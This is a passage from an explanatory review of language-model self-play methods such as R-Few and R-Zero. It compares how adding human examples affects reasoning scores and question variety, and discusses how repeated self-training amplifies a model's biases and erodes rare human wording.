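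More recent methods often combine the two kinds of training. Some, including CORD and CGL, were designed to handle conflicts between the gradients from each kind. R-Few, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, is closer to S2P because it adds human data to self-play. Its two agents start from the same language model. A challenger writes questions and a solver answers them, and the challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time.

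The human data is a small sample of questions and answers from the web. The challenger receives up to five as examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on the human questions alongside the challenger's. Neither agent imitates human text through a supervised loss during self-play, so R-Few isn't strictly S2P. The table compares R-Few with R-Zero, which uses no human data, and General-Reasoner, which trains on the full web collection. Scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

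| Method | Human examples | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Human examples also seemed to keep the questions varied. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions became extremely long. In R-Few, variety and length stayed stable. R-Few also changed how the solver's questions were selected, so the human examples may not account for the whole difference.

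Yu, Liang and colleagues found with R-Few that human data from one subject usually helped most in that subject. S2P's human examples may likewise help most in the subjects they cover. But R-Few's results concern the content and variety of the questions, and don't show whether words kept their human meanings.

### Passing on a model's own biases

In the Bayesian account of iterated learning, a chain of learners strengthens the preferences they already have. This is a risk for SIL because a language model's preferences aren't all human ones. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing biases, provided that learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that text passed along this way gradually comes to suit models instead of people.

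In the chains Guo and colleagues ran without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared early. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" survived much longer.

These changes came sooner when the models sampled more conservatively. The regularity score peaked in the fourth generation at a sampling temperature of 1.0, but in the second at 0.5, which favours the most probable words more strongly. SIL's greedy sampling takes this to the extreme by always picking the most probable word, so it might speed up the loss of rare human wording in a large model.

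Human examples can make a model's writing more varied, but they also bring their own biases. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write new instructions with and without human examples. On a scale that estimates the number of distinct kinds of instruction, the most varied model scored 12.0 without examples. The best way of using a pool of 175 human examples scored 29.1, higher than the pool's own 20.0.

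That experiment involved no repeated training. The same paper warns that over many rounds, self-play can amplify whatever topics and formats are common in the first examples, and that ordinary test scores may not show this at first. In a separate self-training experiment, two Qwen models improved for three rounds, then gained little or got worse with further rounds.
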